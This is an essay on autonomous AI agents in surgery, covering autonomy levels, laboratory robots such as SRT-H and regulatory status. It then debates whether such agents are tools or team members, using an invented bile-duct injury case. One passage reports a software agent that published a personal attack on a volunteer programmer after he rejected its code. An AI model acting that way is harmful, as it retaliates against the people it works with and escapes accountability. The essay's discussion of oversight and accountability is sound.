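# Autonomous AI agents in surgery: tool, team member or colleague, who commands them, and who answers for their errors

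## What autonomous agents do in surgery today, and who else is in the operating room

In autonomous surgery, a machine chooses and carries out part of an operation while a surgeon watches instead of steering. It grew out of robotic surgery, where a surgeon sits at a console and moves mechanical arms inside the patient. A few machines in hospitals already do narrow jobs on their own, such as milling bone for a knee implant. Soft tissue is harder because it moves, bleeds and looks different in every patient. The systems that learn to handle it are still experimental and have operated on live pigs and rabbits and on organs from dead animals.

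An *autonomous clinical agent*, or agent for short, is an AI system, with or without a robot body, that selects and carries out steps of patient care without a human command for each step. This definition excludes most of what hospitals call robotic surgery. Surgeons used the da Vinci robot, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, 2026). Its arms copy the surgeon's hand movements at the console. It cannot act without a human operator's input, according to the 2024 review *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*.

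Software that only advises falls outside the definition too, because its advice has no effect if the surgeon ignores it, whereas an agent keeps cutting while the surgeon looks away. Medtronic's Touch Surgery, for example, labels the video of an operation and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the case ends. Researchers have also built programs that predict where it is safe or dangerous to dissect during a gallbladder operation.

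### The six levels

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a 0-to-5 scale for medical robots in 2017, and most of the literature uses it or a close copy.

| Level | Division of work | A real system |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The human performs every function | da Vinci, copying the surgeon's hands |
| 1, robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control; the robot guides or limits the movement | A research colonoscope that a physician steers with magnets, within built-in limits |
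| 2, task autonomy | The human hands over one defined task and the robot completes it | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet along a treatment map |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The human selects or approves a strategy and the robot performs it | TSolution One, which plans the shaping of a bone and then mills it |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes decisions during the operation; a human supervises | None that reviewers agree on |
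| 5, full autonomy | The robot operates with no human supervision | None |

A level describes a function at a given moment, so one machine can have several. The magnetic colonoscope in the table works at level 1 until the physician wants to look backwards along the bowel. Bending the tip that far by hand is very hard, so an algorithm takes over and the device works at level 2 during the manoeuvre. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), the review that gives this example, also shows how loosely people apply the levels. Its table of milestones puts da Vinci at level 0 on its approval in 2000, at level 1 for a prostate operation in 2001 and at level 2 for tongue operations in 2005, although a surgeon moved the instruments throughout. A one-level difference between two papers may therefore mean very little.

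### What laboratories have shown

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), developed by a group around the engineer Axel Krieger, set the pattern for supervised autonomy in soft-tissue surgery. It was built to stitch two ends of bowel together, a procedure called intestinal anastomosis. As Rivero-Moreno and colleagues describe it, a surgeon exposes the tissue edges by hand, and the system computes where the stitches should go from the tissue's thickness and structure. Once a human approves the plan, the robot sews. If the tissue deforms or shifts beyond a set threshold, the system prompts the surgeon to decide whether to make a new plan. On model bowels, STAR made fewer mistakes than human surgeons, and fluid flowed more smoothly through the joins. The first version dates from 2016, and a keyhole version sutured the intestines of live pigs in 2022. STAR depended on planning software built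 for this one task and on markers that showed the cameras where the tissue was, whereas its successors learn from demonstrations.

The best known of them is SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, on which Krieger also worked. An upper program chooses the next step and puts it into an instruction in ordinary language, and a lower program turns the instruction into movements of the arms. When something has gone slightly wrong, the upper program issues a correction instead of the next step, such as an instruction to move the left gripper closer. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a human can also correct the robot by speaking to it. According to the developers' project page, *SRT-H* (2025), they built in recovery because every step has to succeed, which makes longer procedures more likely to fail. A robot that got each of 17 steps right 99 per cent of the time, but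 could not recover from errors, would finish all 17 only about 84 per cent of the time.

SRT-H performs 17 steps of a cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder. In these steps it clips and cuts two tubes attached to the gallbladder: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube, cuts it, and repeats the clipping and cutting on the right tube. After each action it returns to a home position for a new clip or a change of instrument. The training data consist of more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. In some of them, the demonstrators deliberately began from a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover from it.

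In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested the system on eight previously unseen pig gallbladders. It completed the phase on all eight without human intervention. One of the developers' videos shows the clip applier approaching both tubes at once before the upper program redirects it to one.

Eight successes in eight attempts is impressive, but the sample is small. A robot that failed on one gallbladder in four would still get through eight in a row about one time in ten. The conditions were also easier than in live surgery. Nothing breathed or bled, though the developers did try red dye as a stand-in for blood. Hansen and colleagues report that, for the training specimens, people had already cleared away tissue until both tubes were plainly visible (surgeons call this the critical view of safety), and that a spare robot arm held the organ still. They also excluded about 10 per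 cent of specimens because the anatomy was abnormal, for example where the artery crossed the duct. The robot therefore learned from cases in which people had already identified the two tubes, or at least made them easy to tell apart.

Work on living animals has since advanced. Yee and colleagues, in Seoul, fixed small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. Two robot arms, running a program trained on those recordings, then operated on four other live rabbits with the electric cutting current available, and completed the operation in three. The surgeon pressed a key to tell the program which phase the operation was in, because the vision program meant to recognise the phase from video failed with the endoscope used in the live operations. Current could flow only when five conditions were met, including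 an interlock that the operator controlled. Yee and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim full autonomy. They also found that pre-training on dead tissue "did not change a single in-vivo decision", which is a reason for caution in using SRT-H's results on eight gallbladders to predict how it would perform in patients.

An agent can do operating-room work without touching the patient. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ActOR*, had a humanoid robot tidy a mock operating room. A language model planned the robot's actions, and a camera on the wall helped it find things. The robot put a bottle into the biohazard bin in 14 of 20 trials. Five of the six failures happened because the vision model missed the bottle or mistook something else for it. No patient or staff were in the room.

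### What hospitals use in 2026

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) give the fullest count of cleared machines in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They searched the records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. Their scale has no level 0, so the 86 per cent of robots at level 1 include da Vinci and similar systems. Four robots reached level 2 and three reached level 3.

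These seven robots perform narrowly limited tasks. AquaBeam works within a map of the prostate that the surgeon draws using ultrasound and a camera. CorPath GRX performs a set of automatic movements to help steer instruments through blood vessels. TSolution One mills bone for a hip or knee implant while the surgeon watches the cutting tool, and ARTAS harvests hair follicles for transplant. In each case, Lee and colleagues note, the makers limit the risk by having the surgeon review the automated actions and decide which ones the robot will execute. Little of this automation is AI in the current sense. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA filings, and those features helped align the robot with the patient's anatomy, steer a camera and take measurements.

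In ordinary keyhole surgery, software has advanced furthest in controlling the camera. The Senhance robot can move the endoscope automatically or follow the surgeon's eyes. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, calls control of the view and exposure of tissue natural entry points for autonomy, because automating them relieves the surgeon of a routine burden without displacing judgement. Voice control is much older. AESOP, an arm that held the endoscope and moved it on spoken command, became the first surgical robot with FDA clearance in 1993. Such a voice assistant is not an agent, because a human orders every movement.

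Surgeons still control the newest products for gallbladder surgery. Medtronic (2026) announced in November that the FDA had cleared its Hugo robot, which a surgeon operates from a console, for cholecystectomy. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports European clearance for force feedback on the da Vinci 5, which gives surgeons a better sense of touch without taking over any of their decisions.

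### Whether surgery has reached level 4

A June 2026 column published by the American College of Surgeons gives a much bolder account. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, Jacobs (2026) states that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4 and that only level 5 remains experimental. Lenworth Jacobs is a professor of surgery, and a disclaimer says the views are his and not necessarily the College's. He makes the claim in passing, in a column that mostly argues for standards and oversight. His evidence is a gallbladder removal that a robot performed autonomously in 2025, for which he cites his own earlier column. The description fits SRT-H, but the 2026 column does not mention that SRT-H operated on pig gallbladders outside the body.

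Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot at level 4, but their search ended in December 2023, so it would have missed any cleared since. Two reviews from January 2026 are consistent with their finding. The gastrointestinal review puts most commercial systems at level 0, and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* notes the lack of clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in human patients.

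There is a better argument for Jacobs's conclusion than the one he gives. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, counts laser eye surgery as level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. The review gives robotic bone milling the same grade, but Lee and colleagues put one bone-milling robot, TSolution One, at level 3. The two reviews agree on what such a machine does but differ on whether carrying out a fixed plan without a surgeon's hand on the tool is enough for level 4.

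Yang's wording says the robot makes decisions at level 4, so this is not enough. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues take that to mean that the robot interprets data before and during the operation, uses them to build a plan, and changes the plan as needed. In 2024 they knew of no example. They add that TSolution One cannot tell one type of tissue from another and only makes its scheduled cuts. A robot with that limitation seems unable to decide anything once the milling has begun.

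A narrower claim than Jacobs's would be better supported. SRT-H chooses its next step and its own corrections while people look on, which comes close to level 4 for one phase of one operation in a laboratory. In the 2026 rabbit experiments, the surgeon still had to choose the phase. For patients, the evidence supports level 3 at most. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, describes a publicly funded programme to produce autonomous surgical robots, run by ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. The same workshop concluded that autonomy in medicine will arrive in increments, with humans at the centre.

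### The people in the room

An agent at any of these levels works alongside a surgeon, an anaesthetist, a scrub nurse and a circulating nurse. The surgeon decides what to cut and when, and whether to abandon keyhole surgery and open the abdomen. The *supervising surgeon* is the one who authorises the agent's steps, watches them and is expected to intervene if needed. The anaesthetist decides on drugs, breathing and blood pressure, and judges whether the patient can tolerate more surgery. The scrub nurse stands at the table in sterile dress, decides which instrument to have ready and keeps count of everything that goes into the patient. The circulating nurse works outside the sterile area, fetching supplies, keeping the record and calling for help.

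A trainee is often present as well and performs parts of the operation under supervision. Surgeons were using the word "autonomy" for trainees long before anyone used it for robots. According to *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review from September 2026, trainees can safely take part in robotic gallbladder removal within structured programmes, but how much autonomy they get still varies widely.

These people work together largely through habit. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes how a scrub nurse learns to anticipate each surgeon differently, from unspoken cues and shared expectations. Authority in the room has traditionally belonged to the surgeon. According to the article, surgeons who regard themselves as the sole decision-maker have at times caused catastrophes by failing to address a colleague's concern.

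That old hierarchy rested partly on who could see the operation. In open surgery, only the surgeon and the assistants had a direct view of the operative field, so a nurse had little basis for objecting. Keyhole surgery put the picture on a screen that everyone in the room could see. Console robots then moved the surgeon away from the table, in some designs with the head inside a closed viewer, which makes conversation harder.

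The rest of the change came from outside the operating room, with the recognition that preventable errors were killing thousands of patients and that teams with poor communication had more complications and deaths. Professional bodies made briefings, structured handovers and checklists compulsory. The best-known checklist, the World Health Organization's of 2008, has three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At the second pause, everyone gives their name and role and can raise concerns, on the theory that people who have spoken once will find it easier to speak again. Nurses and trainees now learn that raising safety concerns is their duty, whatever the surgeon's rank.

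A duty to speak up does not require anyone else to act on the concern, and a checklist works better for the pauses in an operation than for the work between them. The surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, is still ultimately responsible for the patient's safety.

### The gallbladder case

Gallbladder removal is a good test case for ideas about agents because it is common, with more than 750,000 cases a year in the United States, and its most feared error is mistaking one duct for another. The cystic duct joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The surgeon must cut the cystic duct and leave the common bile duct intact, but in inflamed tissue the two can lie close together under swelling and scar, and look alike. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) describes bile duct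 injuries as uncommon but serious, and cites evidence that they are more frequent in robot-assisted operations than in ordinary keyhole ones. Some critics attribute the difference to surgeons who are still learning to use the robot.

The following case is invented, and no hospital is known to have an agent like the one described. A patient comes to the operating room with an inflamed gallbladder. The supervising surgeon does the dissection, then hands over to an agent that works at level 3. The surgeon selects the next task, which is to clip and cut the cystic duct and artery. The agent performs it while the surgeon watches the screen and can intervene.

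The agent mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and moves to clip it. The scrub nurse, watching the same image, says it does not look like the right duct. The surgeon hears her, looks at the screen and lets the agent continue. The agent clips and cuts the duct. Bile can no longer flow from the liver to the intestine, and the patient will need another operation to repair the duct.

Two weeks earlier the hospital had received a warning from the manufacturer that the agent recognized anatomy less reliably in inflamed tissue, but nobody passed the warning on to the surgeon.

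## The case for calling the agent a tool

A tool is something people use for their own purposes, and its user or maker gets the credit or blame for what it does. Surgeons already treat most of their equipment this way. If a stapler misfires, the hospital asks whether the surgeon or the manufacturer was at fault. On the tool view, the same should apply to an autonomous clinical agent, however many steps it chooses for itself.

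The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent has no purposes of its own.
2. Nobody can punish the agent, and it cannot answer for what it did.
3. Calling it more than a tool misleads the people who work with it and lets makers and users escape responsibility.
4. People should therefore design, describe and govern it as a tool.

The two best-known proponents of calling the agent a tool are computer scientists. Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) is mainly about household companions and military robots. Ben Shneiderman, in *Human Centered AI* (2021), traces his position to debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know the user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and control. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) treats today's AI agents as a revival of the kind Maes wanted.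 Neither Bryson nor Shneiderman had a machine like SRT-H in mind, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to surgery.

### Whose purposes the agent serves

Bryson's title is harsher than her thesis. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she thinks owning robots is acceptable because a robot can serve without being a person. She doesn't deny that robots act, and she grants that an autonomous robot has its own motivational structure and way of making decisions. But she argues that people choose both, either by programming the robot directly or by deciding how it will learn. In a later post, *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) adds that connecting perception to action does not by itself make something a moral subject, a being whose interests count.

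This premise is harder to defend when the agent learns. SRT-H learned from demonstrations, and Bryson can fairly reply that people decided what to demonstrate. But deciding how a machine learns gives a person much less control over any one choice than holding the scissors does. In the gallbladder case, the agent's goal of clipping the cystic duct came from the developers and the surgeon, but nobody intended it to choose the wrong tube. The first premise is therefore convincing about the agent's goals, but much less so about the choices it makes in pursuing them.

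*The Phantom Agent* raises a legal objection, arguing that intent in law has never simply described a person's state of mind. Courts infer it from conduct or attribute it for practical reasons, so they might find something like intent in an AI system that has no mind. That would not give the agent purposes of its own in Bryson's sense. A court could call the agent's move towards the duct intentional and still make a company pay for the injury.

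### Why the agent cannot answer for an error

Shneiderman writes in *The case against tomorrow's robots looking like people*, an extract from his book on AI design, that computers are never liable or accountable under any legal system, and he expects this to remain true. Bryson argues that punishing a robot would be pointless because it cannot mind frustration or ill treatment unless someone programs it to, and she sees no reason to do so. A hospital can switch the agent off or send it back for retraining, which may protect the next patient but does not punish the agent.

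The agent might still produce a record of what it detected, or even a sentence explaining its choice. But accountability also requires the one who explains to accept other people's judgement. A surgeon who explains an injury to a review board can lose the right to operate and cares about losing it, while the agent has nothing comparable at stake.

Giving an agent legal personality could help its owner avoid debts. Someone might still propose it, along with some money for the agent, so that patients could sue it, since courts fine companies and they have no feelings either. Bryson (2025) repeats the answer she gave with two co-authors in 2017, that an AI with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company". A shell company has little or no business of its own, and its owners can use it to keep debts away from themselves. An agent's owner could do the same by deciding how much money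 the agent held. Bryson has not softened her view since, and titled a recent post *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026).

### What happens when people call it more than a tool

The third premise combines two worries, one about responsibility and one about how people behave.

Bryson illustrates the first with an unstaffed railway station. The machines may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk could, but when an early Sunday train fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The railway has reduced its responsibility from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do, and it chose how much to spend on the machine. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), an essay by a bioethicist who works in neurointensive care, calls the general practice "responsibility laundering". It opens with a software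 agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected its code. The person responsible for the agent eventually contacted Shambaugh, but anonymously.

Shneiderman is more concerned with how the word "teammate" affects behaviour. He cites the researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who argued that people told to see a robot as a teammate expect it to fill a human role and react badly when it cannot. He also thinks the word leads designers to make poor choices. One team building a rescue robot had it send text messages describing what its camera saw, although the operators would have learned more, and sooner, from the video itself.

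These are good reasons for caution, but none of them comes from an operating room. They don't show that a scrub nurse watches an agent less carefully when someone calls it a teammate. The word "tool" could also mislead, since people don't expect a tool to make choices. A surgeon who thinks of the agent as a tool may watch how neatly it cuts and forget to check what it has decided to cut. Shneiderman's advice is for designers, and he doesn't object to users calling their computers teammates.

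### What a tool-like agent would look like

Bryson separates the question of whether a metaphor for robots is accurate from the question of whether it is a good guide to what people should build and how they should sell it. Bryson's later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, argues that people have to choose AI's place in society, because they are constantly making both the machines and the ethics. The fourth step of the argument for calling the agent a tool is therefore partly a proposal. If an agent does not behave like a tool, proponents can say that someone should have built it differently.

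Shneiderman writes that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do "because they, not the machines, are responsible". He wants the possible actions shown on a screen so that a human can choose among them. He also wants every robot to have the equivalent of a flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses.

Calling the agent a tool does not require less automation. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a design can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. The six levels of autonomy for medical robots obscure this, because each step up the scale transfers work from the human to the machine. Shneiderman classes devices that run largely on their own, such as implanted heart pacemakers, as tools he calls "active appliances". A pacemaker works without a command for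 each beat, yet nobody calls it a teammate, so a device can act without step-by-step commands and still be a tool.

A gallbladder agent built this way would outline the duct it was about to clip and wait for the surgeon to confirm. STAR already needed this kind of approval for its stitching plan. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about AI agents in general, favouring semi-autonomous systems over ones that can write and run their own code without limits. If the surgeon learns which duct the agent has chosen only when the clip is already closing, the design fails Shneiderman's standard, but that is no reason to call the agent a colleague.

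### Surgeons who experience the robot as themselves

Many people who work with surgical robots already talk the way Bryson would like. *Human–robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership* (Merdin-Uygur, Ozturkcan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven surgeons, three nurses and an anaesthetist at a large public teaching hospital in Turkey that had used the da Vinci robot since 2010. The interviews took place between October 2022 and January 2023 and lasted 20 to 60 minutes. The interviewers had prepared questions, including whether the robot had ever disobeyed or made a mistake, but could follow up on the answers. Two researchers independently sorted the transcripts into themes, then reconciled their differences.

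A nurse compared the robot to scissors. A urologist compared the surgeon at the console to an excavator driver and found the term "robotic surgeon" ridiculous. Most interviewees described surgeon and robot as fused, which Merdin-Uygur and colleagues call *avatarization*. In avatarization, the surgeon experiences the robot as their own body seeing and moving inside the patient, and takes its successes and failures as their own. A heart surgeon said the robot does whatever the surgeon commands, so "any mistake here would be the surgeon's fault".

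Eleven people in one hospital is a small sample, and one of the surgeons, a manager, had never used the robot. The evidence for the bodily feeling is also weaker than the evidence for ownership of mistakes. Merdin-Uygur and colleagues' quotation about seeming to enter the patient comes from the anaesthetist, who would not normally sit at the console.

Even taken at face value, the finding does not carry over easily to an agent that chooses its own steps. The heart surgeon accepted responsibility for the robot's mistakes on the grounds that the surgeon directs it. A surgeon directs every movement da Vinci makes, but sets the gallbladder agent's task without choosing the duct. Bryson makes the same distinction in her 2010 chapter. She limits her argument to robots with motivation of their own, and excludes remotely operated avatars because they do exactly what their operators decide. One general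 surgeon in the Turkish study imagined a robot operating by itself on commands given in advance. He said there might then be no need for a surgeon, and did not describe the robot as an extension of himself.

A supervising surgeon could still accept blame for an agent's error on different grounds, because they chose to use it and authorised the task. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't make the agent a tool, since surgeons also answer for work they hand to trainees. Merdin-Uygur and colleagues expect higher autonomy to change the relationship, and they worry that the feeling of fusion already encourages surgeons to trust themselves and the machine too much.

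### When software shapes the surgeon's decision

The tool view assumes that the user makes a decision and the tool carries it out, but some surgical software influences the decision itself. Cahill, MacAonghusa and Nunez Duffourc (2026), in *Surgery is Thinking*, base the strongest objection to the tool view on this. They start from the philosophical theory of the extended mind, according to which an object outside the head can be part of someone's thinking if it does work the brain would otherwise do. The object must be constantly available and easy to use, and the person must accept its output more or less automatically. The video image in keyhole surgery may qualify, since it is the surgeon's only view of the anatomy and the surgeon interprets it in light of what they expect to see.

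Cahill and colleagues then divide surgical AI into two kinds. Software that works by *passive externalism* improves what the surgeon has to work with but takes no part in the decision. Their example is a program that digitally removes smoke from the picture when the surgeon burns through tissue. Software that works by *active externalism* takes part in the decision at a critical stage of the operation, as a program that marks where it is safe to dissect around the bile duct would. A surgeon may come to depend on such a program or stop questioning it. Cahill and colleagues say that calling all surgical AI "just another tool" hides both this danger and the possible benefit.

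The boundary is less clear than it appears in the two examples. If perception drives decisions, as Cahill and colleagues insist, a smoke filter that also erased a trace of bile would change the decision too.

A defender of the tool view can accept nearly all of this and reply that a tool may influence its user and remain a tool. A wrong map that sends a walker into a bog is still a map. Cahill and colleagues compare surgical video to a chalkboard on which someone works out an equation, and a chalkboard is plainly a tool. Bryson uses the theory of the extended mind to support the tool view, arguing that if a robot's only goals come from its user, one can regard it as an extension of that user. Rudzicz and Saqur (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, likewise suggest that surgeon and tools may form one hybrid entity, but they hold designers and developers responsible for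 the behaviour of the systems then in use. On liability, Cahill and colleagues too name surgeons, developers and healthcare organisations.

The reply justifies still calling the agent a "tool", but the objection weakens the tool view somewhat. Proponents of that view rely on the user to catch a tool's mistakes. If the software has already influenced what the surgeon sees, the surgeon's check is no longer independent of the software. In the gallbladder case, the surgeon looks at the screen after the nurse speaks and sees an instrument moving steadily towards a tube. That movement may make the tube look like the cystic duct.

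### The tool view and the wrong duct

The tool view handles much of the gallbladder case well. It rules out the excuse that the agent did it and directs investigators to the people involved. The surgeon overrode the nurse's doubt, and the hospital did nothing with the manufacturer's warning about inflamed tissue. Bryson says that damage from a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, or the maker's if the tool was badly made, which brings in product liability law. Her account also allows for blaming the hospital. She writes that blaming a robot is like blaming only the privates for American soldiers' abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that had created their environment.

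Calling the agent a tool works much less well for describing the error. When a surgeon cuts the wrong duct with ordinary scissors, the surgeon chose that duct. Here the agent chose it, and the surgeon failed to overrule the agent. These mistakes have different causes and need different remedies. A surgeon who misreads anatomy may need more practice at dissection, while one who watches a machine misread it needs to know when the machine is likely to be wrong and have enough time to stop it. Recording only "operator error" in an incident report would miss this difference. Recording a tool malfunction would miss it too, because the arms and the clip applier did exactly what the program told them to.

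Suppose the hospital had passed the warning on, the nurse had noticed nothing, and the common bile duct had looked like the cystic duct to everyone in the room. The surgeon would have made no obvious mistake in supervising, and the manufacturer would have disclosed the weakness it knew about. Bryson would still look for a responsible human, perhaps whoever approved the agent for use on inflamed gallbladders. The problem of the responsibility gap is whether such a person always exists. In either version, the agent made the choice that injured the patient, and the people at the table needed a way to predict that choice before the clip closed.

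## The case for calling the agent a team member

Experienced scrub nurses can often tell what a surgeon will do next. In the gallbladder case, nobody at the table could tell which duct the agent had chosen until it moved to clip the wrong one. People who want to call the agent a team member see this as a failure of coordination, which also happens in human teams.

Supporters of the term argue that a team member has a role in a group with a shared goal, relies on the others in carrying out that role, and adjusts to what they do. An agent could fit that description without having feelings, rights or anything to lose. If it does, hospitals should expect from it what they expect from the rest of the team, such as warning the others when it is in trouble.

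Some medical writers call agents teammates without arguing that they are. In *Agentic AI in Dermatology*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) write that AI agents can behave as teammates with assigned roles and responsibilities, but they use "AI agents" and "agentic teammates" interchangeably, which makes every agent a teammate by definition. Most of their examples are office work, such as scheduling, and they advise against handing over high-stakes, irreversible decisions, which in surgery include cutting a duct.

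### Two definitions of a team

Psychologists who study work usually define a team by what its members do. In a widely used definition from 1992, Eduardo Salas and colleagues describe a team as two or more people, each with an assigned role, who interact interdependently and adaptively towards a common goal. Interdependence means the members need each other's work. The gallbladder agent can't clip a duct until the surgeon has exposed it, and the surgeon can't finish removing the gallbladder until the agent has clipped and cut the duct. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, treats interdependence as the central issue in designing machines that work less like tools and more like teammates.

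Apart from the word "people", nothing in this functional definition obviously excludes a machine. *Teaming up with robots* (Abrams, Plum and Rosenthal-von der Pütten, 2025) quotes a stricter definition by the management writer Jon Katzenbach, which requires members to be mutually accountable for their goals and approach. An agent can't meet that condition if, as the tool view holds, it can't answer for what it did. Writers who define teams by their work can therefore disagree about calling the agent a member, depending on whether they count mutual accountability as part of the work.

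Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons (2018) describe "teammate-likeness", the degree to which a person perceives a machine as a teammate instead of a tool. It depends on whether the machine seems able to act on its own, well-meaning, interdependent with the person, interested in a relationship, good at communicating, and able to share the person's understanding of the task. The concept is useful for studying how staff react to a machine, but a robot with a warm voice could seem more like a teammate without becoming any better at adjusting to the people around it.

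The philosopher Michael Bratman sets a different standard. On his account, two people paint a house together, rather than just at the same time, only if each intends that they paint it together and intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Their plans must also fit together, so that one isn't painting blue over the other's red, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. A surgeon and a nurse have such interlocking intentions when both intend that they remove the gallbladder together and each relies on the other's intending it too.

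SRT-H, the laboratory system that clips and cuts the tubes on pig gallbladders, doesn't meet this standard. It chooses its next instruction from camera images and doesn't represent what a surgeon intends or that the surgeon is relying on it. A future agent might come closer, because Bratman explains intentions largely by their role in planning. An intention settles what someone will do, rules out conflicting options and prompts them to work out how to do it. If an agent had states that played this role, including in plans it shared with a surgeon, someone who accepts Bratman's account would need a further reason to deny that they were intentions.

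Critics also object that Bratman's account demands too much even of humans, since small children seem to build towers together before they can think about each other's intentions in this way. That objection is fair for toddlers, but it does little to support calling the agent a team member. A child building a tower notices when the other child stops, and most of what goes wrong between staff and automation involves a failure to notice changes of that kind.

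### What automation needs to be a team player

The most useful account of those failures is still *Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004). It covers what people need in order to coordinate and what a machine would need to join them, and gives four requirements.

The *basic compact* is an agreement, usually unspoken, to work together. Each member accepts the shared goal, sometimes setting aside a short-term goal of their own, and tells the others before dropping out. Members renew the compact by correcting misunderstandings as they notice them.

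*Mutual predictability* means team members can anticipate each other's actions well enough to plan their own. Long experience together helps, and organisations with high staff turnover partly replace it with fixed procedures.

*Directability* is the ability to redirect another member's actions as conditions change. It also requires members to respond to one another's influence.

*Common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the members share. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to check. Similarly, the surgeon and nurse in the gallbladder case looked at the same screen but saw different ducts.

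*How to make automated systems team players*, an earlier work by Christoffersen and Woods (2002), has a shorter list. Users need to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they need to be able to redirect it. Shneiderman would want the same from a tool. If that is all "team player" means, the two camps would build the same machine and disagree only about what to call it. Klein and colleagues also want the machine to interpret people's signals and recognise when a person is having trouble. An outline around the chosen duct would satisfy Shneiderman, but their team player would also register that the nurse had just questioned the choice.

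The table applies the four requirements to three systems: a robot that holds and moves the camera by itself, SRT-H, and a language-model agent that follows the operation through video and speech, runs checks and alerts the staff. The language-model agent is still a proposal, and a version that only gave advice would not count as an autonomous clinical agent.

| System | Basic compact | Mutual predictability | Directability | Common ground |
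|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous camera holder | Fails: it follows a target without accepting a shared goal | Partly met: surgeons can learn its habits, but simple versions only follow instruments | Met in one direction, by voice or gesture in some versions | Fails: it knows little beyond the camera view |
| SRT-H | Fails: it performs its steps whether or not anyone is working with it | Partly met: people know the order of steps, but it doesn't anticipate theirs | Met in one direction, by spoken correction | Fails: staff can read its instructions, but it doesn't know what they know or doubt |
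| Language-model monitor | Unclear: it can say it accepts the goal, but that may not bind its later behaviour | Weakest point: its alerts may vary between similar cases | Met in both directions, if it can prompt the staff as well as take instructions | Partly met: it can follow conversation, but may misread the image |

The camera holder does worst on common ground, but its job requires very little of it. A surgeon who gets a poor view notices at once and can move the camera back. SRT-H has the same weakness in a more dangerous job. Its spoken corrections make it easy to direct, but they help only if someone already knows that it is about to do the wrong thing. The monitor might do better on common ground, for example by connecting the nurse's remark with the manufacturer's warning about inflamed tissue. But staff couldn't be sure that it would warn them every time, and if it usually did,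 they could wrongly take its silence to mean that all was well.

All three have trouble with the compact, as Klein and colleagues expected. They wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter one, and that future agents might at best resemble a young child or a novice, literal-minded and insensitive to nuance. Part of that description is out of date, because language models handle nuance in speech far better than anything available then. The part about commitment is less outdated. A program's statement that it accepts a goal is much weaker evidence of commitment than the same statement from a person who will face consequences for breaking their word.

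Shneiderman repeats a worry about inflated expectations from Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass (2007). Groom and Nass argued that robots lack not only skills but also humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people will find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. Their point about mental models is a strong one in the operating room, where staff often guess what someone will do by asking what they would do themselves. Klein and colleagues also warn that this method fails with machines. But the lack of a self seems less important for narrow work, because a nurse can learn when a camera holder will lose the picture even if it has no self.

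### When the agent hides its own difficulties

Some of the practical advice in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player* applies directly to agents that correct their own mistakes. When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the autopilot can compensate, and the crew may not notice. Once the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is already in trouble, without knowing how it got there.

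SRT-H's ability to correct its own mistakes has a similar drawback. Three corrections in a row on one tube may be the best available sign that the anatomy is unusual. The corrections are already in ordinary language, so a hospital version could show or announce them, and perhaps give a warning when they become frequent.

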